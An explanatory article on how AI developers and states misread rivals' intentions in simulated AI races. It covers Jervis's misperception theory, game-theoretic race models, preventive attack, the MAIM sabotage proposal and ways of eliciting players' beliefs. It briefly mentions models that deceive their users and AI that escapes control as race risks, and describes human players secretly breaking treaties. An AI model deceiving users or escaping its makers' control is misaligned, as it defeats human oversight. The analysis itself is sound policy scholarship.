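# Misreading rivals' intentions in simulated AI races

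## What it means to misread a rival, and what a simulated race is

A simulated AI race is a game about the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence. Players act as AI companies and governments, choose what to research and what to keep secret, and then deal with the consequences. The players are usually people, but in some newer simulations they are AI language models. Researchers use these games to think about how a real race might unfold, which depends a good deal on what the competitors believe about each other.

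Alder and Birch are two invented laboratories. Alder has found a promising way to catch its own models when they deceive their users. The method reveals a lot about how Alder trains those models, so the director moves the project to a locked floor, assigns forty engineers to it and tells nobody outside why. Birch's managers notice that forty good engineers have stopped publishing and that Alder has placed a large order for chips. They conclude that Alder is rushing toward a breakthrough, and they cut their own safety testing to keep up.

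### Capability, intention and error

Birch's managers were right that Alder had the chips and forty engineers working on something secret, but they misread what the director meant to do with them. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, distinguishes misjudging capabilities from misjudging intentions, and points out that leaders can make both errors about third states as well as adversaries.

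The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* gives historical examples of misjudging a rival's capabilities and misjudging its intentions. In the late 1950s, American experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, but a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American ones. The wartime fear of a German atomic bomb was closer to an error about intentions, since Hitler decided against a rapid effort to build one in June 1942 while Allied scientists still thought they were racing him. In practice the two errors overlap, because people tend to infer intentions from capabilities. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, describes American analysts estimating Soviet intent this way, by working out what the Soviets had and assuming the worst they could do with it.

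It is hard to say what counts as being right about a rival's intentions. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject, took a state's intentions to be the ways it expects to act across a wide range of future contingencies (*Hypotheses on Misperception*, 1968). He added that an actor may not know how it will act in some of them. Alder's director, for example, may sincerely want safer models but not know what she would do if the new method also made them far more capable.

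A misperception of intentions is a false belief about what a rival means to do, though the belief may be reasonable. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, distinguished judging a perception by its outcome (whether it matched reality) from judging it by its process (whether it was reasonable on the evidence), and noted that the two tests often give different results. The scientists who feared a German bomb, for example, had good reasons but were mistaken.

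If the locked floor did hold a sprint and the talk of safety were a cover, Birch's managers would have the same belief on the same evidence, but they would be right. This is justified distrust, which means suspicion of a rival who is in fact deceiving or planning to defect. It does not count as misperception, however much damage the resulting race does.

The distinction matters for simulated races because players often cheat. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI futures. In most of them, teams used underhanded tactics in private while publicly criticizing everyone else's conduct. In one example, the Microsoft team signed a treaty against advancing the frontier before the safety research was complete, then secretly kept advancing it. A team that distrusted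 Microsoft in that game would not have been misreading its intentions.

| | Rival means no harm | Rival is deceiving or planning to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Observer suspects the rival | False alarm | Justified distrust |
| Observer trusts the rival | Accurate trust | Miss |

A false alarm reads hostile intent where there is none, and a miss fails to see hostile intent that is there. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A player who suspects everybody will never commit a miss, and will seem to judge rivals well in a game full of cheats. Jervis saw a similar pattern in professional diplomats, whose job is to catch threats early. He thought they would rarely mistake an aggressor for a peaceful state but would make the opposite mistake more often. Before the First World War, the permanent officials of the British Foreign Office overestimated German aggressiveness. Jervis compared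 diplomats with police students in an experiment where advanced students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, though nobody could say which group saw the pictures accurately.

Jervis's general hypothesis was that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, so that false alarms outnumber misses. He did not conclude that leaders should correct for this tendency. Suppose a needless arms race has probability *p* and does harm *C*, while wrongly trusting a hostile state has probability *q* and does harm *D*. If *pC* is smaller than *qD*, leaders who lean towards suspicion may serve their own values quite well despite their errors. The hypothesis is a judgement from historical cases, and Jervis later conceded that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful dealings, so there is some doubt about whether false alarms do outnumber misses.

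### The security dilemma and two models of conflict

Secrecy protected Alder from theft and made Birch's managers feel less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the classic account of this problem, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. States usually can't protect themselves the way a householder can, by putting bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whatever Britain intended.

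Jervis used Rousseau's stag hunt to show how peaceful parties end up competing. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter ranks the outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: sharing the stag, catching a rabbit while the others wait, everyone chasing rabbits, and waiting for the stag after someone else has left. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to race.

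In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis set out two opposed accounts of how such situations turn into conflict. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2017 course notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compare them. In the spiral model, fearful rivals mistake each other for aggressors. One side punishes the other, expecting better behaviour, but the other becomes frightened or offended and behaves worse. The punisher decides that the punishment was too mild and adds more. Two sides with only minor differences can end up at war this way.

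In the deterrence model, each side misjudges the other. One side makes a concession to an aggressor and expects goodwill in return, but the aggressor infers that threats work and makes further demands. When the conceding side finally stands firm, the aggressor doesn't believe it and goes too far.

The two models imply opposite policies. If the spiral model fits Alder and Birch, Birch's managers should offer reassurance, perhaps by exchanging visits or publicly promising to keep up their own testing. If the deterrence model fits, Alder's director will take that offer as a sign of fear, and the managers would do better to match her supply of chips. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list conditions that make concessions more dangerous: the other side is an aggressor and knows it, its demands are illegitimate, it is strong, or the thing conceded would help it take more later. Computing power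 seems to be a clear example of the last condition. Appeasement may be safer, however, with aggressors who sincerely believe they are the injured party.

Choosing between the models requires knowing the rival's intentions, but those intentions are the point in dispute. Jervis argued that spiral theorists and deterrence theorists of the 1960s disagreed about the Soviet Union because they perceived its intentions differently, and that their general theories, values and methods had little to do with it. Knowing about the security dilemma does not help much either. British leaders of the 1930s were alert to the danger of provoking a merely insecure Germany, partly because of how they explained the First World War, and Jervis thought this alertness predisposed them to mistake Hitler for a man with limited grievances.

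A race between two peaceful sides is also weaker evidence of misreading than it looks. If Alder's director can't prove what is on the locked floor, Birch's managers may sensibly prepare for the worst even if they think it unlikely. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Another set of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds, and distinguishes these from the tragic spirals that security competition itself produces. The two kinds of spiral can look identical from the outside, so telling them apart requires knowing what the players believed.

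### Two ways to get a rival wrong

Two of the fourteen hypotheses in the 1968 paper are especially relevant to an AI race. One is that people see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Jervis attributed this partly to ignorance of how the other side makes its decisions. Observers see only the finished policy and construct a rational plan to explain it, even though they know that no such plan would explain their own policy. A quarrel between the United States and Germany over Samoa in the late 1880s is an example, although Jervis used it to illustrate a different hypothesis, that actions meant to project a certain image may not turn out as planned. Agents of both countries on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy,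 so each grew more suspicious of the other even though both were trying to settle the dispute.

Something similar could easily happen to Birch's managers. Perhaps a different department of Alder ordered the chips, and the engineers stopped publishing because a lawyer told them to, but an outsider would see both as parts of one plan.

The other hypothesis is that people who aren't hiding their intentions assume that others perceive those intentions accurately. Jervis traced this reasoning in a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told Senator Tom Connally that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He said any nation that claimed to be its target should recall the biblical line that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth." Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. On this reasoning, we are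 peaceful and the other side knows it, so if it objects, it must be planning something. The mistake is in assuming that the other side knows, and it makes every defensive reaction look like proof of guilt.

Alder's director could make this mistake even if she had no prior distrust of Birch. Everyone in her building knows that the locked floor is a safety project, so when Birch starts hiring to match, she may well wonder what an honest competitor would fear. The two errors also reinforce each other, because a director who believes that her own motives are obvious and that Birch acts as one mind has no innocent explanation left for Birch's actions.

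### Who can misread whom

Alder and Birch are both developers, but other pairings of rivals matter too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw some races strictly between companies, more between state-backed companies, and a large minority directly between states.

A developer and its own government can misread each other too. In Intelligence Rising, American companies acted behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies did. Companies also worked hard to persuade officials that safety mattered, while often giving it a low priority themselves. An official who took them at their word committed a miss. The players of the Chinese government and the Chinese company, by contrast, spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, though nobody had told them to. An American player who assumed that the Chinese side was a single actor would therefore have been right in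 the game, but the game can't settle whether that would be right about China.

The evidence on misreading between states is even thinner. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI expert Missy Cummings's point that AI advances are relatively easy to fake, and that a convincing pretence could lead other countries to chase capabilities that nobody can reach. This is an error about capability, but leaders who believe a rival has made a secret breakthrough will soon form a view about how the rival plans to use it. The pairs also overlap, because a government watching a foreign company has to decide whether it is seeing a business plan or a national strategy, as in the Samoa case.

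### Kinds of simulation, and why the rival has to be live

The loosest kind of simulation is free role-play. Players take roles, say what they do, and argue about it, while a facilitator runs the game and improvises what their moves lead to. Intelligence Rising worked like this until mid-2019.

Its designers then turned it into a structured tabletop exercise, a discussion-based game in which people play assigned roles through a scenario led by a facilitator. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to at most two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. A team can keep its policy actions or its research allocation secret, in which case the facilitator resolves the move in private. Dice help decide the outcome. The goal is "radically transformative AI", defined in the game as AI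 that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

In a repeated experimental game, two players choose over and over whether to cooperate or defect, and the experimenter fixes the payoff for each combination in advance. These games make it easy to see whether expectations change behaviour, and Jervis drew on laboratory results of this type, but they leave out nearly all of the story, and playing one is very different from running a company. A language-model simulation includes the story but has no human players. The experimenter tells an AI language model to act as a leader, state or firm, and can run the same crisis hundreds of times. Nuclear-era crisis games assigned roles to people in much the same way.

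Whether the rival is scripted or live matters for the study of misreading in all of these. A live rival is a person with intentions of their own, whereas a scripted rival exists only in the scenario text.

A scripted rival has no intentions for players to misread. Intention, on Jervis's definition, covers how an actor expects to behave across many contingencies, and a scripted rival has no behaviour beyond what is written. Suppose the players in an exercise read that a foreign laboratory has gone quiet, and one calls it a sprint while another calls it a safety project. Neither is wrong, because there is nobody in that laboratory. The scenario's writer could add an answer key declaring the project peaceful, but then the players would be guessing what the writer had in mind, and the key wouldn't cover moves the writer didn't foresee.

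A live rival has intentions, and a researcher can ask what they plan to do and what the others think they plan to do. The researcher needs the answers before the rival moves, since people sometimes adjust their views afterwards to fit what they have done. Being able to ask is an advantage over studying history. Jervis warned that the intentions of actual states may be impossible to determine even after the fact, with all the relevant records open.

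But even with a live rival, someone still has to record both what each team intends and what the other teams expect it to do. In some Intelligence Rising games with an AI treaty, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply or try to defect, and usually at least one team defected. Those answers are close to a record of true intentions. The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, though, relies on the facilitators' reflections, helped by forms they had filled in after 17 of the 43 games. Its account of the method doesn't mention teams writing down what they expected of each other. The study is decent evidence that deception was common, but nobody recorded how often the other teams anticipated it.

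## When a mistaken belief about a rival changes the outcome of a race

A player can be badly wrong about a rival and still do what they would have done with perfect knowledge. Whether a misreading matters depends on the payoffs, meaning what each side gains or loses under each combination of choices. Payoffs differ between formal models of AI races, so a mistaken belief can do a lot of damage in some models and none in others.

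### A worked example

Suppose Alder and Birch must each choose once between racing and restraint, which means finishing their safety tests. Neither sees the other's choice. The table gives illustrative payoffs for Birch, and Alder's mirror them.

| | Alder restrains | Alder races |
|---|---|---|
| Birch restrains | 10 | 0 |
| Birch races | 8 | 4 |

This is an assurance game, with the same order of preferences as the stag hunt.

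Let *p* be the probability that Birch's managers assign to Alder showing restraint. Restraint is worth 10*p* to Birch, and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 4*p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 10*p* ≥ 4 + 4*p*, so the managers should hold back only if *p* is at least two thirds.

Now suppose the true chance is 0.8 and the managers believe it is 0.6. By their estimate, racing is worth 6.4 and restraint 6, so they race. At the true chance, racing is worth 7.2 and restraint 8, so their mistake leaves them 0.8 worse off.

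The size of the error matters less than whether it moves the managers' belief across the two-thirds threshold. Managers who put the chance that Alder will restrain at 0.7 when it is really 0.95 are off by 0.25 but lose nothing, because they would restrain either way. The threshold is above one half because a miss is worse than a false alarm. Birch loses 4 points from a miss if Alder is certain to race, but only 2 from a false alarm if Alder is certain to restrain.

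The loss of 0.8 also assumes that Alder's choice stays the same, but it may change. Alder's director is making the same calculation, and if she guesses that Birch's managers doubt her, she has to lower her estimate of the chance that Birch will restrain. Once that estimate drops below two thirds, she races too, and each side gets 4 instead of the 10 it could have had. Birch's managers see Alder racing and conclude that they were right. This is a small version of the spiral model, and it's a problem for researchers because the managers' mistaken belief looks correct by the time anyone checks it.

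The director could race even when she is sure that Birch wants joint restraint, if she thinks Birch's managers don't trust her.

If the payoff from racing against a restrained rival is 12 instead of 8, and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 4 + 8*p*, which is more than 10*p* for every possible value of *p*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the rival does, although both sides would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Managers do better by racing whether they believe the probability that Alder will show restraint is 0.6, 0.8 or even 1. Better intelligence about Alder would improve their forecast but not change their choice, so an observer who blamed the race on mistrust would be wrong.

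### What turns one game into the other

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive both games from a single model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could take over most or all of the mental work that matters to an economy or a military.

Two countries each choose a baseline strategy or an accelerated one, which goes faster by giving less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost *c* on both, which represents dangers such as new weapons of mass destruction,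 AI that nobody controls, or a war between great powers.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so the move gains it (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before the shared cost. The switch between the two games depends on how that gain compares with *c*:

- If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*, they are in a coordination game. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, and both countries prefer joint restraint.

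Birch's first set of payoffs fits this model if *A* is 18, *B* is 2, *x* is 0.25 and *c* is 6. The gain from racing alone is 0.25 × (18 − 2), or 4, which is less than the shared cost, *c*. If *c* is halved to 3, the same countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

The model's two-thirds threshold is the gain divided by the cost, here 4/6. A country should show restraint if it thinks its rival is at least that likely to do the same. If the cost were 40, a 10 percent chance would be enough. If it were only slightly above 4, the country would need to be almost certain, and a little unfounded suspicion would start a race. If it were below 4, the required chance would be more than 100 percent, so no belief about the rival could justify restraint.

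Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks. They list this as a limitation of the model, and it is a serious one for studying misreading because governments may disagree about the shared cost, *c*, more than about anything else. Suppose American officials put *c* at 6 and Chinese officials put it at 3. The Americans are then in an assurance game and the Chinese are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the Americans wrongly assume that Beijing shares their alarm, they will expect it to hold back, and they will hold back alone and get nothing. If Beijing does share their alarm but the Americans expect it to race, they will start a race that neither side wanted.

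A real race also involves many decisions. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma know how many rounds they will play, they should both race in the last one. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If nobody knows when the game will end, the threat of future punishment can keep both sides restrained. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the game ends when AGI arrives. Each round has a fixed chance of passing without AGI, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If that chance is high enough, and joint restraint earns more per round than joint racing, countries can sustain restraint even where a single decision would be a prisoner's dilemma.

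Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both countries restrain until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Beliefs matter a great deal because each country has to judge whether its rival has cheated. If each side has a 5 percent chance per round of mistaking innocent behaviour for cheating, the chance that restraint lasts ten rounds is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent, even if nobody ever cheats. Abraham and colleagues put a lot of weight on verification because punishment works only if countries can detect defection.

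*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, so a state would sabotage its rival even if it correctly believed the rival was peaceful. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that AGI breakthroughs might produce. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

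Repeated play can make restraint possible in the first RAND paper but makes matters worse in the second. Shared danger has a similar effect in both. When Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI whose goals its makers didn't intend, cooperation becomes possible again, roughly as it does when *c* rises in the earlier model. False alarms therefore do more harm just as cooperation becomes worth having.

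### Knowing how strong the rival is

Another group of models concerns what rivals know about each other's capability. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

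A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At zero enmity, teams don't care who wins. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when the maximum *µ* is larger. When *µ* is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilled one by cutting safety, but when it is large, cutting safety gives little advantage.

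Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level, under three assumptions about information. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters little, moderate enmity (*µ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |
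| Skill matters a lot, maximum enmity (*µ* = 4, *e* = 1) | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Complete ignorance, in which a team knows neither its own strength nor its rivals', is the safest condition in both rows and is never worse than the others anywhere in the model. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

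A team that learns its own capability may discover that it is weak and has to gamble to stay in the race. When every team knows every capability, the danger comes from close contests. If the leader is ahead by a margin *d* and picks safety level *s*, the runner-up can win only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning would then be worth roughly *s* − *d* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is 0.6. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, that level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 80 percent.

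Public information is sometimes safer than private information because a team that sees it is far ahead can take fewer risks. This advantage disappears when skill matters a lot. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if that capability is low, and it then wins only if all the others are weak too. With public information, two strong teams can still see that they are closely matched and take risks to win.

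Nobody in this model is mistaken, though. Teams with private information don't know their rivals' strength, but they know the correct odds, and in equilibrium their expectations about everyone's behaviour are correct. The model shows the effects of not knowing a rival's capability, rather than those of a false belief about its plans. Intentions enter only through the enmity figure, which is the same for every team and known to all of them.

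How bad it is to lose depends partly on what the winner plans to do with the AI, so misreading a rival's plans might change the risk of disaster. As a rough illustration, suppose two teams have no information about capability and *µ* is 0.5. If the correct level of enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If each team wrongly believes that the other's success would be as bad as a disaster, enmity becomes 1 and the chance rises to 75 percent.

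Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states face the same trade-off between safety and performance, but luck also affects who wins. A parameter called decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins about 62 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and over 99 percent when *m* is 10.

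More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities leads states that turn out to be far apart to compete less, but leads states that turn out to be close to cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information about capabilities is mostly safer than private information. They also consider cases where the risk depends on both the winner's and the loser's safety efforts. The more it depends on the loser's, the more dangerous the race, because safety becomes a public good that each side would prefer the other to provide.

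The two states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model also know each other's aims. The researchers place their work among studies of uncertainty about capabilities, and separate it from research on psychological errors such as excessive pessimism about the intent behind a rival's arms buildup. In history, uncertainty about capabilities and misjudgments of intent sometimes overlap. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the American atomic bomb project as a case of uncertainty about German progress, and quote Einstein's later remark that, had he known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb." But the wartime fear was also about intentions, since Allied scientists believed that Germany was still racing to build a bomb.

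Recommendations for transparency in an AI race therefore need to specify what should be disclosed. In the assurance game, proof that Alder is keeping to its safety tests would help Birch's managers by raising their estimate of *p*. They would learn nothing about *p* from proof that Alder is only a week behind, and in a highly decisive race that proof could make them drop their own tests.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

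A state that fears losing the race may launch a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, rather than speed up its own work. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI could tempt states into such attacks. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a wide range of tasks, and consider what the political consequences would be if progress toward it continued.

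Their account, which Clark (2025) quotes in a revised form in *Import AI 430*, is that preventive attacks are most likely when a state expects a large shift in power that will leave it exposed to a hostile rival, and believes that force is a cost-effective way to stop its decline. Both conditions are beliefs, so the state has to judge how far the rival has got, what AGI will do for the rival, whether the rival will use the advantage aggressively, and whether an attack will work.

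A simplified calculation shows how one wrong judgement can change a leader's decision about whether to attack. Suppose she sees an 80 percent chance that a rival will gain a decisive lead, and a 60 percent chance that the rival would use that lead to dominate her country. The chance of domination is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent. If domination is counted as a loss of 100 and an attack would work half the time, attacking prevents an average loss of 24. If the attack itself causes a loss of 20, it looks worthwhile. But if the true chance that the rival would abuse its lead is 30 percent, attacking prevents an average loss of only 12. Even with perfect intelligence about the rival's laboratories, the leader could therefore start a war that she would have rejected had she known the true chance.

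Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely in absolute terms. They look at three scenarios and find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This may be because a state that already has AGI no longer has to guess how powerful AGI is, though it would still have to guess what a rival would do after catching up.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract reposted on an Argentine university site, raises the possibility that doubts about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong. The same doubts could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or near the danger is. Preventive-attack theory therefore doesn't predict that a misreading will lead to war. A leader who underestimates AGI, or thinks it is decades away,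 may leave a hostile project alone, and that mistake might look like good judgement for years.

Clark warns that if the danger of attack depends on leaders believing in powerful AI, people who advise governments could make an attack more likely by explaining powerful AI to them. He calls this a trap because keeping leaders uninformed is also an unattractive policy.

### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

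Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposal for states to deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, after Hendrycks proposed it earlier that year with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. A state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities across nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expect great powers to interfere before that happens, starting with covert action against training runs and escalating to physical attacks on data centres if necessary.

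The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, a state acts before its rival has done anything to it, so it has to judge what the rival's unfinished project is about to become.

Critics have focused on this point. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line, and that AI development has no equivalent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* tests MAIM against standard conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and concludes that it falls short in its current form.

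In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, assuming the United States leads the race. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

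Each step depends on how one country reads the other. In the first, China has good spies and can probably follow American laboratories' technical work. But Delaney notes that more of China's influential figures doubt that scaling up language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, they could follow the entire American project and still be surprised by the result. In the second step, the United States could increase its computing power gradually and never give China a clear moment to act. In the third, American leaders might mistake a sincere threat for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

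A rival's peaceful intentions matter little under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia would take no comfort from American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Delaney doubts that anything the United States said beforehand could bind it once it had superintelligence, when the usual international pressures would no longer apply. A state could therefore sabotage a project that it knew to be well meant, because it couldn't rely on those intentions lasting. The intentions of the state threatening sabotage matter more, because its rival has to work out whether the threat is serious and whether a damaged data centre is a warning or the start of a war.

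In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks that governments would get these judgements wrong. He argues that it's hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's progress reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for an attack. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, in what he and his RAND colleagues have called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single step would give one country total dominance. If he's right, a state that attacked to stop a sudden takeover would be reacting to a danger that didn't exist.

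Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. States that can't see what their rivals are doing will be tempted to strike early, and MAIM at least gives them talks about red lines, a ladder of escalating responses, and inspections. They name one red line, an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They say most projections have this taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that red lines needn't be exact. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat.

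This reply is right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't make Chinese data centres any easier to see into. But a government that has publicly promised to act on its reading of a rival's progress may find it harder to wait for better information, so misreading that progress could have worse consequences. The inspections would help with this, but they are the part of the plan that most needs the rivals' cooperation.

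Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since the prospect of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can tell who did it. They also argue that early sabotage can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. These claims are in tension, because an anonymous attack is a poor signal. Engineers at the damaged site might blame an accident, a criminal gang or the wrong country, and even if they guessed the culprit, they might not know which of their activities had provoked the attack.

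Some researchers would rather make attacks pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own AI infrastructure. A government that had adopted MAIM could see the second part of that plan as hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its development and rejects demands for transparency, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions." A country that buried its data centres for fear of attack could therefore convince its rival that an attack was justified.

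## How beliefs about rivals are elicited and scored

For more than twenty years, economists have asked players in laboratory games to predict each other's moves, and most of their procedure would work in a tabletop exercise about Alder and Birch.

### Recording the plan and the prediction

Suppose two teams of players take the parts of Alder and Birch. Each turn then has four steps:

1. Alder's team privately writes down what it intends to do, choosing from options that the researcher defined beforehand, such as finishing the safety tests, dropping them, or sabotaging Birch.
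2. Birch's team writes down how likely it thinks each option is, before it sees the move.
3. Alder's team moves, and the facilitator reveals the move.
4. The researcher scores the prediction against the plan.

The definitions have to come first. Otherwise the researcher ends up deciding what counted as hostile after seeing how everybody reacted.

The experiments in *M Equilibrium* (2018) followed nearly the same steps with very simple games. Players chose a move and, on the same screen, used a slider to set the percentage chance that their opponent would make each choice. Once everyone had answered, they saw what the opponent had done and whether their prediction was close enough to win a prize. Software can also collect predictions from AI players. The language models in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) forecast their opponent's action every turn.

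The researcher scores a team's prediction against the rival's written plan, because a move in an AI race may not match the intention behind it. For example, Alder's team may order a full set of safety tests and then lose them to a bad dice roll, so that it looks to Birch's team as if the laboratory skipped its tests. In a game where players only pick from a short list, the move is a good enough record of the intention.

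A plan for one turn still captures little of an intention, which covers many possible situations. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) comes closer by asking players for a whole strategy and for their beliefs about other people's strategies. Players chose from ten strategies, practised against themselves first, and then watched each game play out round by round. But people who commit to a strategy in advance may behave differently from people who decide as they go. Ten strategies also wouldn't cover everything a company might do, but Alder's team could at least answer a few conditional questions, such as what it would do if Birch fell six months behind.

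### Scoring one prediction

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. The truth counts as 1 if Alder planned to race and 0 if it didn't. If Birch's team gave a 70 percent chance of racing and Alder did plan to race, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If Alder planned restraint, the score is 0.7², or 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a team that always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

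Because the difference is squared, a team gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If Birch's team believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, it expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A team that believes the chance is 70 percent expects a score of 0.21 if it states 70 percent and 0.30 if it states 100 percent.

A single bad score is weak evidence that a team misreads its rivals. A team that gives a 70 percent chance that a rival will race should still expect restraint three times in ten, so the researcher needs to average scores over many predictions.

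Experimenters often pay players for good predictions, using formulas that can be hard to follow. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) cites an experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson in which people gave more accurate answers when the experimenters told them only that honesty would pay best than when they explained the formula. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) found that complex methods do not systematically do better than just asking. This finding is useful for games with officials, who are unlikely to be motivated by a few dollars.

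### Separating ability from suspicion

Suppose a rival makes 100 moves, 30 of which are hostile according to the rival's private orders. A player sees each move and labels it hostile or harmless.

| | Hostile by private order | Harmless by private order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player calls it hostile | 24 | 21 | 45 |
| Player calls it harmless | 6 | 49 | 55 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

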